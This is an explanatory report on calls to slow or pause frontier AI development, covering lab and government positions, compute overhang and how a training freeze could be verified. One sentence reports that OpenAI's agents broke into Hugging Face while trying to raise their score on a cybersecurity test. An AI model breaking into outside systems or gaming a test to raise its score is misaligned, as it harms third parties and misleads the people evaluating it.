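Chipmakers and cloud companies have so far roughly taken the sides that suit how they make money. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a San Francisco conference in September to "Run as fast as you can". Hsiao's *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (2026) reports that he had also suggested the labs' alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks was partly a sales pitch. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, whose company earns money by serving models, backed Anthropic's call to slow down. So did OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon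 Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, as Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In September, Amodei wrote that limits on the speed of progress need coordination across the industry. Some of that coordination would be legally difficult without government support, because competitors generally aren't allowed to agree to hold back their products.

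Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but any lab that kept going would pull ahead. Income from existing models makes slowing down cheaper but doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat. Even so, labs have paused training on their own for short periods. Altman said OpenAI did so after its agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

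Some outsiders doubt that the labs mean it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* notes that Anthropic's June proposal came days after it confidentially filed to go public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Musk would never agree to one. Musk did endorse Amodei's plan three months later, but endorsing it doesn't commit him to following it.

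The US government hasn't supported a freeze. David Sacks, the White House's AI chief, told the labs in September that they needed neither permission nor an antitrust exemption to slow down, and accused them of wanting a cartel, according to 凤凰网's *硅谷AI大厂踩刹车，英伟达和白宫先慌了* (2026). The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei says its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. In mid-September, Parekh said both Washington and Beijing had declined to join the call for a slowdown.

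Even opponents of regulation who would never support a "pause" seem comfortable with moving compute from research to products, which is the best evidence that inference makes a slowdown easier to adopt. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might do this and that Sacks has made a similar point. The idea may appeal to Meta partly because, as Leicht notes, the company is better at distributing products than at research breakthroughs. The think tank IFP would encourage the same shift if automated AI research passed a set risk threshold.

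Pause advocates want to go further. Lifland would stop AI R&D as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is the training compute that labs could use but don't, usually because a rule prevents them. It would build up during any freeze that let chip sales continue. If the world's stock of chips doubles every year, a two-year freeze ends with four times as many chips as at the start. A lab that trained its last model on 100,000 chips for three months could then use 400,000 for the same time, or repeat that run in about three weeks.

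Weaker demand for chips would slow the growth of the chip stock but not stop it. In the middle scenario, the stock would grow from 100 chips to 242 in the first year, instead of to 300.

Without a freeze, labs would have had at least as many chips, but they would have scaled up in steps, and researchers could have studied the models from each step. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains that if labs caught up quickly after a pause, safety researchers would have less time with each new level of capability. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if labs can largely catch up to where they would have been.

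OpenAI's recent jump in pretraining may be a small example of catching up, if gw is right that the company applied two years of stored-up research at once.

Unused research makes the problem worse. A rule that delays training runs but lets labs keep finding better methods creates what Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls "software overhang." If those methods doubled the value of each operation every year, the first run after a two-year freeze could be worth 16 times as much as the last one before it. Other countries could also steal the methods and use them first.

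Some of the new chips would be hard to use for pretraining, because companies would have bought them and their networks only for serving. To train, a lab would also have to take chips away from paying customers. But reinforcement learning could use much of this hardware.

#### What supporters and critics of a pause say

Supporters of a freeze argue that the extra time would be worth the risk. Even Amodei thinks another year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, so a short freeze followed by a rush wouldn't satisfy him.

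A limit on chips would prevent the overhang, but it would also remove much of the political case for a freeze, because chipmakers would lose nearly all of their planned orders instead of 29%. AI Futures Project has proposed a different safeguard for international agreements, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Countries could keep adding chips, but the new ones would be destroyed if the agreement collapsed.

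Governments could also end a freeze gradually. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends caps that rise over time or taxes with a variable rate, partly because nobody knows in advance when a slowdown will matter most. Suppose training compute stayed flat for two years while the chip stock quadrupled. If a regulator then let training compute quadruple every year while the stock kept doubling annually, training would regain its old share of the chips in two more years. Throughout that period, labs would press the regulator to loosen the limits faster.

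Leicht considers it a blunder to stop AI and then resume from a worse position. He has argued that conditions today are unusually good, with little compute overhang, several competing developers and democratic control of the chip supply chain. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that this treats a pause like a new draw from a fixed set of possible futures. The objection is fair, because a pause is meant to improve the odds. But Leicht's point about overhang still matters, because a freeze with unrestricted chip sales would build up the overhang that he says is now small.

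The overhang may reassure people who worry mainly about China. The US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. The US could use that compute to speed up research again, or to run more AI workers in its economy and military. If frontier labs have the same share of compute in both countries, a 15% limit would still leave US labs with 1.35 times as much research compute as Chinese labs have in total. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its compute and the US couldn't.

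### Telling training from inference

A ban on training alone is harder to check than a complete shutdown, because the same chips can train models and serve them. But a complete shutdown becomes less acceptable as more people and businesses depend on inference. So although the shift to inference makes a training freeze more affordable, it also increases the need to distinguish training from inference.

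Researchers disagree about whether inspectors can verify how compute is divided between training and inference. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists this among the things that can be verified now or soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that it's unclear whether automatic classification of workloads would be reliable enough for agreements between countries. Inspectors would find it much easier to verify the division at a company that opened its records than in a country that was trying to deceive them.

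Within one country, auditors could examine a lab's records and interview its staff. AI Futures Project thinks protecting whistleblowers might even be enough if penalties were harsh. But Dean and Larsen argue that basic disclosures wouldn't withstand a determined attempt to cheat, so they recommend much stronger audits. Lifland argues that nearly every plan short of switching off the chips needs a verified account of how labs use them, even if the rules don't mention compute.

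Verifying an international freeze would require equipment that doesn't exist yet. One idea is to modify data centers so that their chips can only run models, not train them. That would also reduce the overhang, because a lab couldn't quickly return those chips to training. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement, list "inference-only retrofit kits" among the things engineers still need to build and test. Until the kits are ready, an international freeze might require most chips to be shut down for a while, and labs would then lose the income that was supposed to make the freeze affordable.

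Good monitoring wouldn't guarantee that countries kept to a freeze. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that inspectors can find a violation but can't give a government a reason to stay in an agreement as its leaders, technology and relative power change. Inference revenue doesn't give it much reason either, because a country would earn that revenue whether or not it kept the agreement.
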